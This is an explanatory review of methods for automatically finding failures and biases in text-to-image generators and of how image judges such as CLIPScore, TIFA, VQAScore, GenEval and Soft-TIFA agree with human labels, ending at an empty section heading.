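Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives rewards and learns to favour the actions that bring the highest rewards. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and rewarded the agent for the model's failures. Each attempt starts from one of 21 sentences with blanks. The agent fills the blanks with a personal attribute, a profession and a place, choosing from three of each, so it has 27 possible actions. One resulting prompt describes a unique scientist brainstorming in a corporate office.

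In one version of the experiment, people rated each image for bias and for quality, and the reward was the average product of the two ratings. The other version used CLIP, which can turn both text and images into embeddings and so measure how well they match:

R = 100 · (1 − cos(e_prompt, e_image))

Here e_prompt and e_image are the embeddings of the prompt and the image, and cos is their cosine similarity. The reward is high when the image does not match the prompt. Sagar and colleagues found that the agent learned similar behaviour from both rewards and concluded that CLIP could replace people. This is doubtful for bias, because the formula scores one image at a time and cannot detect a skew across many images.

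The agent uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward, Q(s, a), from taking action a with sentence s. Most of the time early on, it picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest estimate. After each attempt it corrects the estimate. The standard rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward, α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets how much the best estimate for the next situation, s′, counts. Sagar and colleagues use this rule for what they call microscopic exploration, in which the agent starts from a known case and changes it in small steps. Macroscopic exploration jumps between distant combinations and uses a simpler rule. The idea is to survey the whole space first and then examine the interesting parts closely. Small steps make more sense for rotating a photograph by a few degrees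 than for replacing "scientist" with "artist", and the rewards they give for Stable Diffusion are for the macroscopic kind.

The result is a map that Sagar and colleagues call a failure landscape. Its three axes are the attribute, the profession and the place, and the colour of each point shows how strongly the agent favours that combination. The map also shows which combinations the agent has never tried, which a plain list of failures would not. The colours can't be read as failure rates, because they come from converting the Q-values into probabilities that add up to 1 across all the actions. A bright point means only that the combination did worse than the others, and the map would look the same if every combination became worse by the same amount.

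They report a count of 85 failures on Stable Diffusion for the agent, 31 for random search and at most 28 for several greedy searches. The count is probably how often each search hit its most frequent failure, not how many different failures it found. For random search on one image classifier, the reported count is 33 and the entropy, a measure of how evenly the results are spread, is 6.92. With 125 possible actions, that entropy must be in bits, but 33 failures could give at most about 5 bits. If so, an agent can get a high count by finding one bad combination and returning to it.

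*LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024), a follow-up to the same researchers' earlier work, compared a deep Q-network with two other algorithms, PPO and A2C, using GPT-4o to write the sentences and score the images. The Q-network chose its most frequent combination 812 times, while PPO and A2C chose theirs 26 and 47 times. The entropy of the choices, which is higher when they are more varied, was 1.67 for the Q-network, 5.95 for PPO and 5.60 for A2C. The Q-network tends to keep repeating whichever action looks best early on, whereas PPO and A2C draw their actions from a probability distribution and so keep trying alternatives.

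The Q-network, which concentrated on one combination, earned less total reward (about 362,000) than PPO (445,000) or A2C (437,000). Each algorithm also ended with a different combination as its worst failure, so the "worst" prompt from one run may reflect the algorithm as much as the generator.

The vocabulary limits this kind of search as well. GPT-4o's sentences contained 1,310 different words, compared with 61 in the original set, but the agent still chose only an attribute, a profession and a place. Before the main search began, the follow-up also dropped words whose average reward was low. This saves time, but it can remove a word that causes a failure only in one combination.

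Reinforcement learning may do better when the agent can write freely. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained a model to ask questions that image-reading models answer incorrectly. The trained model found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and its questions grew more complex during training. The gain is modest, and the study did not target image generators.

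### Sentences that the encoder confuses

If a text encoder gives "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" almost the same embedding, the generator has little information to distinguish them, and at least one of the two pictures will probably be wrong. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced MultiMon, a system that searches for such pairs. Because the search generates no images, it takes little enough computation to compare every pair of sentences in a large collection.

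MultiMon uses DistilRoBERTa, a language model that also turns sentences into embeddings, to tell sentences that CLIP confuses from ones that really mean the same thing. The search keeps the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity among those whose DistilRoBERTa similarity is below 0.7. GPT-4 then describes the general mistakes behind these pairs, such as ignoring "not" or confusing who does what to whom. Finally, a language model writes new pairs from each description, and MultiMon counts a pair as successful if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88.

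With GPT-4, the system found 14 kinds of failure, and for 12 of them at least half of the new pairs were successful. Without the 150 pairs to read, GPT-4 named only 2 of the 14, and its descriptions led to successful pairs 29.3% of the time, so it was not simply recalling known weaknesses of CLIP. The failures found also depended on where the sentences came from. Confusion about time turned up only in COCO Captions, and confusion about numbers only in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing language models.

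Similar embeddings do not prove that an image will be wrong, so Tong and colleagues also checked the images. They took 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a version that started with random pairs, and generated images with Midjourney 5.1 or one of three Stable Diffusion models, the newest of them from 2023. Two of the researchers labelled the images without knowing which method had produced them. At least one image was wrong in 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20% of the others. Because one wrong image is enough for a pair to count as a failure, as few as 40% of the individual images from MultiMon's pairs could have been wrong.

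Some pairs also differ in meaning without requiring different pictures. A stationary wind turbine and a spinning one can look identical in a still image, though not in a video.

MultiMon can miss a pair if DistilRoBERTa also confuses the two sentences. It can't detect failures that arise after the encoder, such as when scissors are encoded correctly but the generator can't draw them. It needs access to a text encoder but not the generator, so testing a closed generator depends on failures carrying over from another encoder. Tong and colleagues tried 27 prompts on two generators that don't rely on CLIP in the same way. About 71% led to failures on DeepFloyd, which uses T5, and 69% on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. The researchers had already picked these prompts as illustrations, so the rates may be higher than for a random selection.

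Running the whole MultiMon search again on T5 produced eight kinds of failure. Tong and colleagues describe two of them, ambiguous pronouns and confusion about time, as unique to T5, although their results for CLIP also include confusion about time. The overlap suggests that a new encoder may share many of the old weaknesses, but finding its new ones requires running MultiMon again.

### Reading the generator before it finishes

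Bias-Guided Prompt Search looks for prompts that mention no gender or race but produce mostly one kind of person. A language model, Mistral 7B, writes the prompt one token at a time, and small detectors inside the generator steer its choice of words. Each detector is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the generator's internal activations and turns it into a probability that the finished image will show, for example, a man. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* gives the score of a prompt s as

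J(a, s) = log P(s) + λ · log( (1/K) · Σ P(a | zᵢ, s) )

The first term is high when the language model rates the prompt as natural and consistent with its instructions. In the second, P(a | zᵢ, s) is the detector's probability of attribute a with starting noise zᵢ, and the sum runs over K samples of noise. The weight λ sets how much bias counts relative to natural wording. Averaging over several samples keeps the search from relying on a single seed, as SAGE does for each word.

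The search keeps ten unfinished prompts and considers 100 possible continuations at each step. For each continuation, it runs one denoising step on ten half-denoised images, which it prepares once and reuses. The detectors score the resulting activations, and the search keeps the ten highest-scoring continuations. A 20-token prompt takes 20,000 passes through the network, or about 2.4 minutes on an H100 data-centre graphics card.

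This takes less compute than finishing every image, and the search needs no gradients. But it needs the generator's activations, and someone has to train detectors on them first. Access to activations is grey-box access in the study's terms, and an outside tester does not have it with a closed model.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts from the unguided language model produced men in 69% of images. Telling the language model to bias its prompts subtly towards men raised this to 85%, and the detectors raised it to 91%. The detectors helped more when the target was women, whose share rose from 27% without guidance to 46% with the instruction and 66% with the detectors. Small changes in wording can have large effects. "Artist" produced 58% men, but adding "focusing intently" raised this to 79%, while adding "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women.

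The benefit is less clear on other generators. On a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to reduce bias, the detectors raised the share of men to 76%, compared with 73% for the simple instruction, a difference within the margin of error. On FLUX, the instruction alone gave 81% men, and the best result with detectors was 68%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the figures were 79% and 71%. To save computing time, the guided searches on these two newer models used one sample of noise instead of ten, so they did not fully test the method. Still, there is little evidence that the detectors are worth using on recent generators.

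Stronger guidance also makes the prompts less natural. GPT-5 rated their plausibility at 3.76 on average for the unguided language model and 2.60 at λ = 100. At that setting, 16% to 17% of the prompts for the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 revealed the gender, and the researchers removed them before measuring bias. PEZ, a gradient-based search, revealed the gender in over 90% of its prompts. The detectors can only find attributes they were trained to recognise, and the language model's own stereotypes influence the search.

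### Single prompts, minimal concepts and maps

The four methods return different things, so their failure counts can't be compared. One of MultiMon's 14 kinds of failure can cover hundreds of prompts, while FailureAtlas counts each failing combination separately.

| Search | What guides it | What it returns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailureAtlas | The judge's answers about 25 images | Minimal failing concepts, arranged in a map | Scenes with several objects, and anything below a failed combination |
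| Reinforcement learning | A reward for each image | A map of a small vocabulary | Combinations that the agent rarely or never tries |
| MultiMon | Similarity between text embeddings | Descriptions of general failures, with example pairs | Failures that arise after the text encoder |
| Bias-Guided Prompt Search | Detectors inside the generator | Single prompts in ordinary language | Any attribute without a detector |

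These differences affect whether a search can find the prompt with the cat chasing dogs. FailureAtlas can't build it, because it combines only one entity with attributes and so can't include the dogs. The agent could reach it only if someone had put the words in its lists. MultiMon might pair it with "dogs chasing a cat", but that would reveal that the roles are confused, not that Stable Diffusion 2.1 often drew an unidentifiable creature. Bias-Guided Prompt Search would need a detector for cats and a different goal.

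A developer can act on a minimal concept such as "bent keys" more easily than on a full prompt, because the concept shows what the generator needs to learn. A full prompt is better evidence of what a user might run into. MultiMon's descriptions help with writing more tests, and a map helps an auditor see which areas the search has covered.

Only FailureAtlas and reinforcement learning can run on a closed generator using only prompts and images. Cost is then the main obstacle, since the search of Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 11 million images. A tester who pays for each image would have to use a much smaller vocabulary and rely on the predictor to choose what to test first.

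## How does a program decide whether the object is in the image?

Suppose a search tests the prompt "a photo of a cat" and the generator draws a cat behind a sofa, with only its head and one paw showing above the backrest. Almost anyone would say there is a cat in the picture, so the reference label is a pass, and a judge that fails the image raises a false alarm. Judges work differently, and the half-hidden cat causes a different problem for each. The scores for this image below are invented.

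### Classifiers and detectors

An image classifier takes the whole picture and returns a probability for every category on a fixed list. The probabilities add up to 1, so a high probability for one category leaves less for the others. For the cat behind the sofa, a classifier might give 0.70 to the sofa and 0.15 to all the kinds of cat together. That is a fair description of what fills the picture, but a rule that requires a probability of 0.5 for "cat" would count the image as a failure. Classifiers typically cause this error when a small or partly hidden object shares the picture with a larger one. They also don't locate objects or count them.

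An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The sofa no longer lowers the cat's score, because each gets its own box. The list might contain "couch, 0.97", "cat, 0.62" and "dog, 0.34", with the last two boxes around the same head. A program then discards every box below the confidence threshold, so this cat counts as present at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.9.

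Many detectors put several boxes on one object, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression removes the extras. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any box with the same label that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the next highest box left. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. But two cats curled up together can also have boxes that overlap heavily, and the program may then count only one cat. If a post hides the middle of a cat, the head and the tail may get separate boxes that barely overlap, so that the program counts two cats.

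### CLIP similarity

CLIPScore, a common measure, is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the prompt, with negative values set to zero. It works with any prompt, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of objects. But the output is a single number with no natural pass mark. In *GENEVAL*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) scored images from five generators and one set of real photographs this way, on a scale from 0 to 100, and all the averages fell between 27.3 and 36.7. Someone has to choose a cut-off before a score of 29 for the half-hidden cat can count as a pass or a fail.

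CLIP's typical error, which MultiMon exposed, is to confuse who does what to whom. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, attribute this to a text encoder that can treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words. They tested judges on Winoground, where each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A judge has to match both captions to the right images. People did this for 85.5% of the items and CLIPScore for 7.8%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing. Word order matters a great deal in "a photo of a cat chasing dogs" but not in "a photo of a cat".

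### Questions about the picture

Another kind of judge answers questions about the image. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, had the language model GPT-3 pick out the elements of a prompt and write two questions about each. For "a photo of three dogs", the word "three" leads to "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?". Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program drops any question on which the two models disagree. A visual question answering model then answers the remaining questions from the picture. The score is the share it gets right:

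TIFA = (1/N) · Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, aᵢ is the answer the prompt implies, âᵢ is the model's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For the half-hidden cat, the model might answer "yes" to "is there a cat?" but "dog" to "what animal is in the picture?", which gives a score of 0.5.

On 800 images that people had rated from 1 to 5, TIFA's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. Hu, Liu and colleagues also had people answer 1,029 of the questions, and the best of five answering models matched their answers 84.5% of the time. When that model's answer didn't match the prompt, the error was in the picture in more than three quarters of cases and in the model's answer in the rest. The generators in that test were no newer than Stable Diffusion 2.1. A better generator makes fewer errors, so the answering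 model's mistakes account for a larger share of the reported failures.

Lin and colleagues' method, VQAScore, asks one question about the whole prompt and uses the probability of the answer "Yes":

VQAScore = P( "Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no." )

The half-hidden cat might score 0.81, which preserves some of the model's uncertainty. The probability is useful because models that answer questions about images tend to say "Yes". Lin and colleagues found that the popular model LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to 80% of a set of Winoground questions for which the right answer was "No". A program that relies on such a model's yes-or-no answers will miss failures, but the model may still give a higher probability to the better of two pictures. The best version of VQAScore correctly matched 46.0% of the Winoground pairs, well ahead of CLIPScore but still far behind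 people.

Multimodal language models can also check whether the object is in the image, using longer instructions. They can choose from a list, as in FailureAtlas, or explain their decision.

### GenEval's checks

GenEval, the benchmark on which scores have risen to about 0.90, uses a detector for most of its checks. Ghosh and colleagues wrote its 553 prompts from templates, using the 80 object names in COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. The detector, Mask2Former, was trained on the same collection. It returns a box, a score and a mask that marks the pixels belonging to the object.

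The program first checks whether the object is present by looking for a box with the right label and a confidence above 0.3. This is the only test for "a photo of a cat", and the half-hidden cat passes with a confidence of 0.62. Extra objects don't make an image fail, so an image of three books and two laptops passes for a prompt that asks for a book and a laptop.

For a counting prompt, the number of boxes has to match the number of objects requested. The detector tends to put too many low-confidence boxes on groups of objects, so Ghosh and colleagues raised the confidence threshold to 0.9 for this task. Removing overlapping boxes didn't help. The stricter threshold can cause a false alarm when an object is partly hidden. If the prompt asks for two cats and the partly hidden one scores 0.62, the program counts one cat and fails a correct picture.

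To check colour, the program crops the image to the object's box and uses the mask to paint the background grey. CLIP then compares the crop with phrases such as "a photo of a red car", one for each of ten colours, and the program picks the colour in the closest phrase. This method can pick the wrong colour for an object with holes, because the mask may include whatever shows through them.

Position depends on the centres of the boxes. Object B is to the right of object A if

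x_B > x_A + 0.1 · (w_A + w_B)

where x is the horizontal centre of a box and w is its width. The added margin is there because people do not see two merged objects as lying to the left or right of each other. The rule works in two dimensions, so a correct picture of a suitcase under a table can fail because the two boxes overlap. A half-hidden object adds another complication, since its box may cover only the visible part and have its centre in the wrong place.

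An image passes only if it passes every check that applies to its prompt. Unlike CLIPScore, the program can also report which check failed.

### The 2023 validation

Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval's verdicts with labels from five people on each of 1,200 images. A third of the images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a third from the largest DeepFloyd model, and a third were real images that CLIP had retrieved from a web collection. GenEval's verdicts matched the annotators' labels 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval's verdicts matched theirs 91% of the time.

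CLIPScore came close, with 80% overall and 87% on the unanimous images, after Ghosh and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each task. The results by task show where a detector helps.

| Task | GenEval and people | CLIPScore and people | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 95.3% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Two objects | 79.9% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Counting | 82.3% | 73.4% | 90.1% |
| Colour | 80.8% | 82.7% | 85.4% |
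| Position | 82.3% | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| Two objects, two colours | 79.9% | 73.2% | 85.3% |

CLIPScore did slightly better than GenEval's detector at judging whether an object is in the image. GenEval did better on counting, position and matching colours to objects. On position, its judgements matched people's more often than people's judgements matched each other.

The 95.3% for single objects is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the images in that task were correct. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

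κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If people pass 99% of the images and the judge passes 96%, they will agree on 95.1% by chance, so an observed agreement of 95.3% gives a kappa of about 0.04. Ghosh and colleagues found a kappa of about 0 for GenEval on this task. The sample had too few missing objects to show whether the judge could detect them, which is its job in a search for failures.

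The colour check agrees much better with annotators when the object is isolated. On prompts with two objects and two colours, kappa was 0.01 when CLIP was given the whole image and 0.49 when it was given a cropped image with a grey background. Kappa between annotators was 0.65.

### The 2025 audit

Developers kept using GenEval to compare new generators, often reporting gains of two or three points over earlier ones. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether its pass/fail results still matched human judgments. They ran the 553 prompts on eight generators released between 2022 and 2025, and ran longer, rewritten versions on six of those generators. Three people labelled each image, which gave 23,226 annotations. The table shows the percentage of images that passed with the original prompts.

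| Generator | GenEval | People | People minus GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

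GenEval scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 slightly higher than people did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image much lower. People ranked Gemini first, while GenEval ranked it behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. With rewritten prompts, people passed at least 94.8% of the images from each of the four newest generators, so the benchmark had little left to measure.

The consequences are worse for red-teaming than for ranking generators. GenEval marked 24.6% of Gemini's images as failures, while people marked 6.9%. Even if GenEval caught every real failure, the remaining 17.7 percentage points were false alarms, so at least 72% of the failures it reported for this generator were correct images.

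### Why the gap grew

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. They attribute it to new generators drawing pictures that look less and less like the detector's training photographs, which come from the COCO dataset. In COCO, a dining table usually appears from above, with chairs or people around it. The detector recognised the table in Stable Diffusion 2.1's picture with a confidence of 0.91. When Bagel drew a dining table, the detector labelled it a bench, and GenEval recorded the table as missing.

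Unusual prompts make the detector less reliable. One GenEval prompt asks for a toothbrush above a bus. Stable Diffusion 2.1 left out the toothbrush, so the judge was right to fail the image. Bagel drew a toothbrush in the air above the bus, and the detector labelled it a bird. In COCO images, toothbrushes tend to be in bathrooms or in someone's hand, whereas things in the sky are often birds. The judge did well on such prompts while generators failed them, but began to make mistakes when a generator succeeded.

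But the gap would also have grown if the judge's error rates had never changed. Suppose people pass a share h of the images, the judge fails a share f of the correct ones, and it passes a share m of the failures. Then

human score − reported score = h · f − (1 − h) · m

A better generator raises h, so the judge has more correct images to wrongly reject and fewer failures to miss. With f fixed at 20% and m at 19%, the judge would score Stable Diffusion 2.1 about 2 points too high and Gemini about 17 points too low, close to what Kamath and colleagues found. These rates were chosen to fit the two ends of the table, and they give too large a gap for Qwen-Image, so the real error rates must vary between generators. The overall trend is therefore weaker evidence of drift than individual cases like the dining table. Measuring the rates of false alarms and misses separately for each generator would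 show how much the judge itself had worsened.

### Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues replaced the benchmark and the judge. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each made up of three to ten "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, counts or relations. Its judge, Soft-TIFA, asks one question for each atom, as TIFA does, but keeps the probability of the right answer, as VQAScore does. Because templates generate both the prompts and the questions, no part of a prompt goes unchecked. The score for an image is

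Soft-TIFA = mean of P(a₁), P(a₂), …, P(a_N)

where P(aᵢ) is the probability that the answering model gives to the right answer for atom i. The arithmetic mean estimates how many atoms are right. The geometric mean, the N-th root of the product, estimates whether the whole prompt is right, because one very low probability pulls it down sharply.

Kamath and colleagues give an example in which FLUX.1-dev was asked for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. The picture had the right objects, colour, material and arrangement but the wrong numbers of bicycles and cows. The answering model gave 0.99 to each of the five correct atoms and less than one in ten million to each of the two counts. The arithmetic mean of the seven scores is 0.71, close to the fraction of atoms that were correct, and the geometric mean is 0.01.

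AUROC measures how well a scoring method agrees with people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so chance is 50%. With the open model Qwen3-VL answering the questions, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. With GPT-4o answering, VQAScore scored higher than Soft-TIFA, at 91.2% compared with 90.6%.

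AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the scores can be too high or too low overall even when AUROC is high. On the original GenEval 2 prompts, people passed 31.0% of Gemini's images, while Gemini's average Soft-TIFA score was 44.6%. This is partly because people fail an image if even one atom is wrong, and Soft-TIFA's geometric mean is more lenient. If six atoms each have a probability of 100% and the seventh has a probability of 1%, the geometric mean is still 52%.

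The judge is also much too strict about verbs. In images from the four newest generators, people accepted 65.0% of actions such as chasing and jumping over, while Soft-TIFA gave those actions an average score of 31.4%. A search that used Soft-TIFA to test "a photo of a cat chasing dogs" could report that the chasing is missing from many pictures that people would accept.

Scores can still drift when a question-answering model replaces the detector. Kamath and colleagues tried three generations of Qwen's answering model, from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each agreed well with people on generators older than itself and less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA declined less. Replacing the newest answering model with the oldest lowered Soft-TIFA's AUROC by 1.5 points and VQAScore's by 5.4. Simple questions about single atoms may be easier to answer when the picture looks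 unfamiliar, though the test covers only about three years of generators.

### Multimodal models as judges

FineGRAIN, the test of 27 types of failure, uses two models so that the one examining the picture usually isn't told what it should contain. A language model reads the prompt and writes a neutral question, such as how many dogs there are. A multimodal model answers it from the picture, and the language model compares the answer with the prompt. Hayes and colleagues did this because a multimodal model that has read the prompt is more likely to say the picture matches it. For the half-hidden cat, "what animals are in this picture?" is harder to answer than "is there a cat?", but the answer is better evidence.

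FineGRAIN agreed with human labels on 67.4% of images, and VQAScore agreed on 57.7% when a score of 0.9 counted as a pass. One prompt asked for a person hitting a drum with sand on it. VQAScore gave the only correct picture 0.909 and two wrong ones more than 0.95.

The 67.4% is a weak result, because people failed about two thirds of the images in the study and a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them about as often. The comparison is rough, because Hayes and colleagues describe leaving out prompts that every generator got right or every generator got wrong. The same problem affects their best categories. They report near-human performance on counting several objects and on long passages of text, but people had failed every image from all five generators in both categories, so a judge could match those labels without being able to recognise a correct count.

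Hayes and colleagues got more encouraging results when they compared three open multimodal models with people on 750 prompts. The models agreed with people 74% to 77% of the time, and closed models did slightly better on most tasks. The model judges often overlooked distorted anatomy, and sometimes dismissed it as an optical illusion.

The 2026 benchmark GenOlympiad gets much better agreement by giving the model easier jobs. Its makers, Hu and colleagues, use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. If a prompt asks for eight blue caps, the system doesn't ask whether there are eight. It works through these steps:

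1. The model locates the caps, and the system draws a box around each one on the image.
2. The model checks whether each box really contains a blue cap. If a box is wrong, the system tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
3. An ordinary program counts the boxes and compares the total with the prompt.

Hu and colleagues call this evidence grounding. They tested it on 117 hard questions, using the majority answer of three people as the reference. The model matched the reference on 68.4% of the questions without grounding and 91.5% with it. The same model answered in both conditions, so many of the errors it made without grounding must have come from asking it to find, count and compare in a single step. On a larger set of 365 questions, the whole system agreed with people 95.3% of the time.

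Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.6 changed few verdicts, and each pair of models agreed on over 96% of the questions. The result therefore doesn't depend on one model, but the verdicts could still be wrong, because the models may make the same mistakes.

Grounding takes an average of 59.5 calls to the judge per image, so a search that makes 25 images for each prompt would need about 1,500 calls per prompt. It also leaves some images without a verdict, because the system withholds the task instead of guessing when the boxes are still wrong after the last attempt. Hidden objects are one cause, so the half-hidden cat might get no score.

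Withholding a result is more honest than guessing, but it changes which images the score covers. Weaker generators had far more tasks withheld, and the rank correlation between a generator's strict score and its share of grounding failures was −0.92. If many of the withheld images were bad, the published scores overstate how well the weaker generators perform.

The system in *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) handles doubtful evidence differently. It checks an image against a list of requirements, mostly with detectors and similar tools, and marks each one as satisfied, violated or uncertain. It normally accepts an image only when every requirement is satisfied, and otherwise edits it or generates another. This suits a system meant to produce good pictures, but a red-teaming search that counted "uncertain" as a failure could report a failure just because a cat is half hidden.

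### What human labels can settle

All these agreement figures treat the human label as the truth. This is reasonable for many images. In Kamath and colleagues' audit of GenEval, all three annotators agreed on 85.1% of the images. People also agree more when the question is specific. In the TIFA study, Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) was 0.67 for ratings from 1 to 5 and 0.88 for questions about particular elements.

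Some of this agreement comes from the instructions. Ghosh and colleagues told annotators to count objects that were visible "either fully or partially". Kamath and colleagues told theirs to accept a partly visible object if they could identify it clearly and unambiguously. The cat behind the sofa passes under both rules. If only the tip of its tail showed, it might pass under the first rule but not the second. The same instructions also said that a burger is a kind of sandwich, and that "above" can mean higher in the scene or higher in the flat image. The tester has to make these decisions about what the prompt means, because adding annotators doesn't settle them.

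A majority vote among three yes-or-no responses always produces an answer, even if the image is ambiguous. A judge that agrees with the one dissenting annotator then counts as wrong. Leaving out the disputed images avoids this, but it also removes the cases hardest for a judge. The 91% agreement in GenEval's first validation covers only the 72% of images that annotators did not dispute. A search that follows low scores can easily end up among the disputed ones.

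The way researchers collect labels can also change the result. In *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 100,000 annotations using four forms of question, and found that a metric could do better in one setting and worse in another. Labels used to check GenEval differ too. Ghosh and colleagues' annotators gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 57%, while Kamath and colleagues' annotators passed 42.5% of its images. The two studies used different samples of images and different questions, so neither figure is necessarily wrong. But by Ghosh and colleagues' 2023 labels, GenEval was already scoring this generator 7 points too low, and DeepFloyd's largest model 11 points too low, in the year GenEval came out. The small gap at the start of the drift therefore depends partly on whose labels serve as the reference.

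Kamath and colleagues validated Soft-TIFA with one annotator per image, which they considered sufficient because three annotators had agreed unanimously on 91% of a pilot sample of 200. One label per image is enough to compare judges over thousands of images, where individual mistakes tend to average out, but it is weaker evidence that a particular image is a failure. To establish a single failure, a tester needs several people to label the image, a written rule for partly visible objects, and a record of how many of the labelers disagreed.

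## How much do the judge and its threshold change the score?

The confidence threshold is the score a detected object needs to count as present. Changing it can change the reported failure rate several-fold on the same images.

### One set of images, three failure rates

In this invented example, a generator makes 100 images from the prompt "a photo of a cat", and people find a cat in 90 of them, so the true failure rate is 10%. With a confidence threshold of 0.1, the detector finds the cat in 88 of those 90 images, but it also reports a cat in 6 of the 10 images that have none. At 0.3, it finds 80 of the 90 cats and makes 2 false reports, and at 0.7, it finds 60 and makes no false reports.

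| Confidence threshold | False alarms | Misses | Reported failure rate | Real failures among those reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 6 | 6% | 4 of 6 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 18% | 8 of 18 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 0 | 40% | 10 of 40 |

Raising the threshold makes the detector overlook more real cats, which adds false alarms, and mistake fewer cushions for cats, which removes misses. No threshold avoids both errors, because some cushions score higher than some half-hidden cats. At some threshold between 0.1 and 0.3, the detector would make equal numbers of each error, and they would cancel out in the failure rate. If it made four of each, the tester would report the correct failure rate of 10%, even though four of the ten reported failures would be good pictures of cats.

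The best threshold depends on the measure. The detector agrees with people most often at a threshold of 0.1, on 92 of the 100 images. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is highest at a threshold of 0.3, where it is 0.51, compared with 0.46 at a threshold of 0.1 and 0.29 at a threshold of 0.7.

Another common measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of reported cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the judge reports):

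F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is highest (0.96) at a threshold of 0.1 when the detector is scored on finding cats, but highest (0.57) at 0.3 when it is scored on finding failures. A tester who tunes a detector to find cats may therefore end up with the wrong threshold for finding failures. The right threshold also depends on whether people will check every reported failure. If they will, 0.7 is attractive, because they would find all ten real failures by checking 40 images. Without that check, three quarters of the reported failures would be wrong.

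### An audit of 6,240 images

Li, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) measured such effects on real images in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* by keeping the images fixed and changing the judge. They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied seeds. Their prompts all involve counting. Some ask for two to four cell phones, chairs or traffic lights. Others ask for one object with a given number of parts, such as a clover with three or four leaflets, a dresser with four to six drawers, a power strip with four to six sockets, or a turbine with three or four blades.

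With three wordings for each object, there are 57 combinations of object, number and wording. Two generators, Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev, each made 50 or 60 images for each combination, for a total of 6,240. The researchers fixed the prompts before running any judge on the full set, so they could not choose prompts that would make the judges look bad. Most of their results use the first 20 images from each generator for each combination, or 2,280 images.

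One of the researchers labelled all 6,240 images, first deciding whether each image was countable. The researcher rejected an image if it had blurred or merged objects, a missing object, or extra objects that made the request unclear. If the image was countable, the researcher recorded the number of objects. An image passed only if it was countable and showed the number requested.

A second researcher independently labelled a sample of 280 images and all 360 traffic-light images in the test set. On the sample of 280, the two researchers agreed on pass or fail for 94.6% of the images, with a kappa of 0.844. They agreed on whether an image was countable for 94.3%, but kappa was only 0.636 because nearly all the images were countable. When both called an image countable, they gave the same number 98.4% of the time. Deciding which images to reject was harder, especially for traffic lights, where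 agreement on pass or fail dropped to 86.4%.

A third researcher then labelled the same images. Using the consensus of all three, where they reached one, raised the average kappa of 20 language-model judges from 0.539 to 0.563, a small increase compared with the differences between the judges. But all three annotators co-wrote the study, so they shared an understanding of the rules that outsiders might not have.

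### What the threshold did

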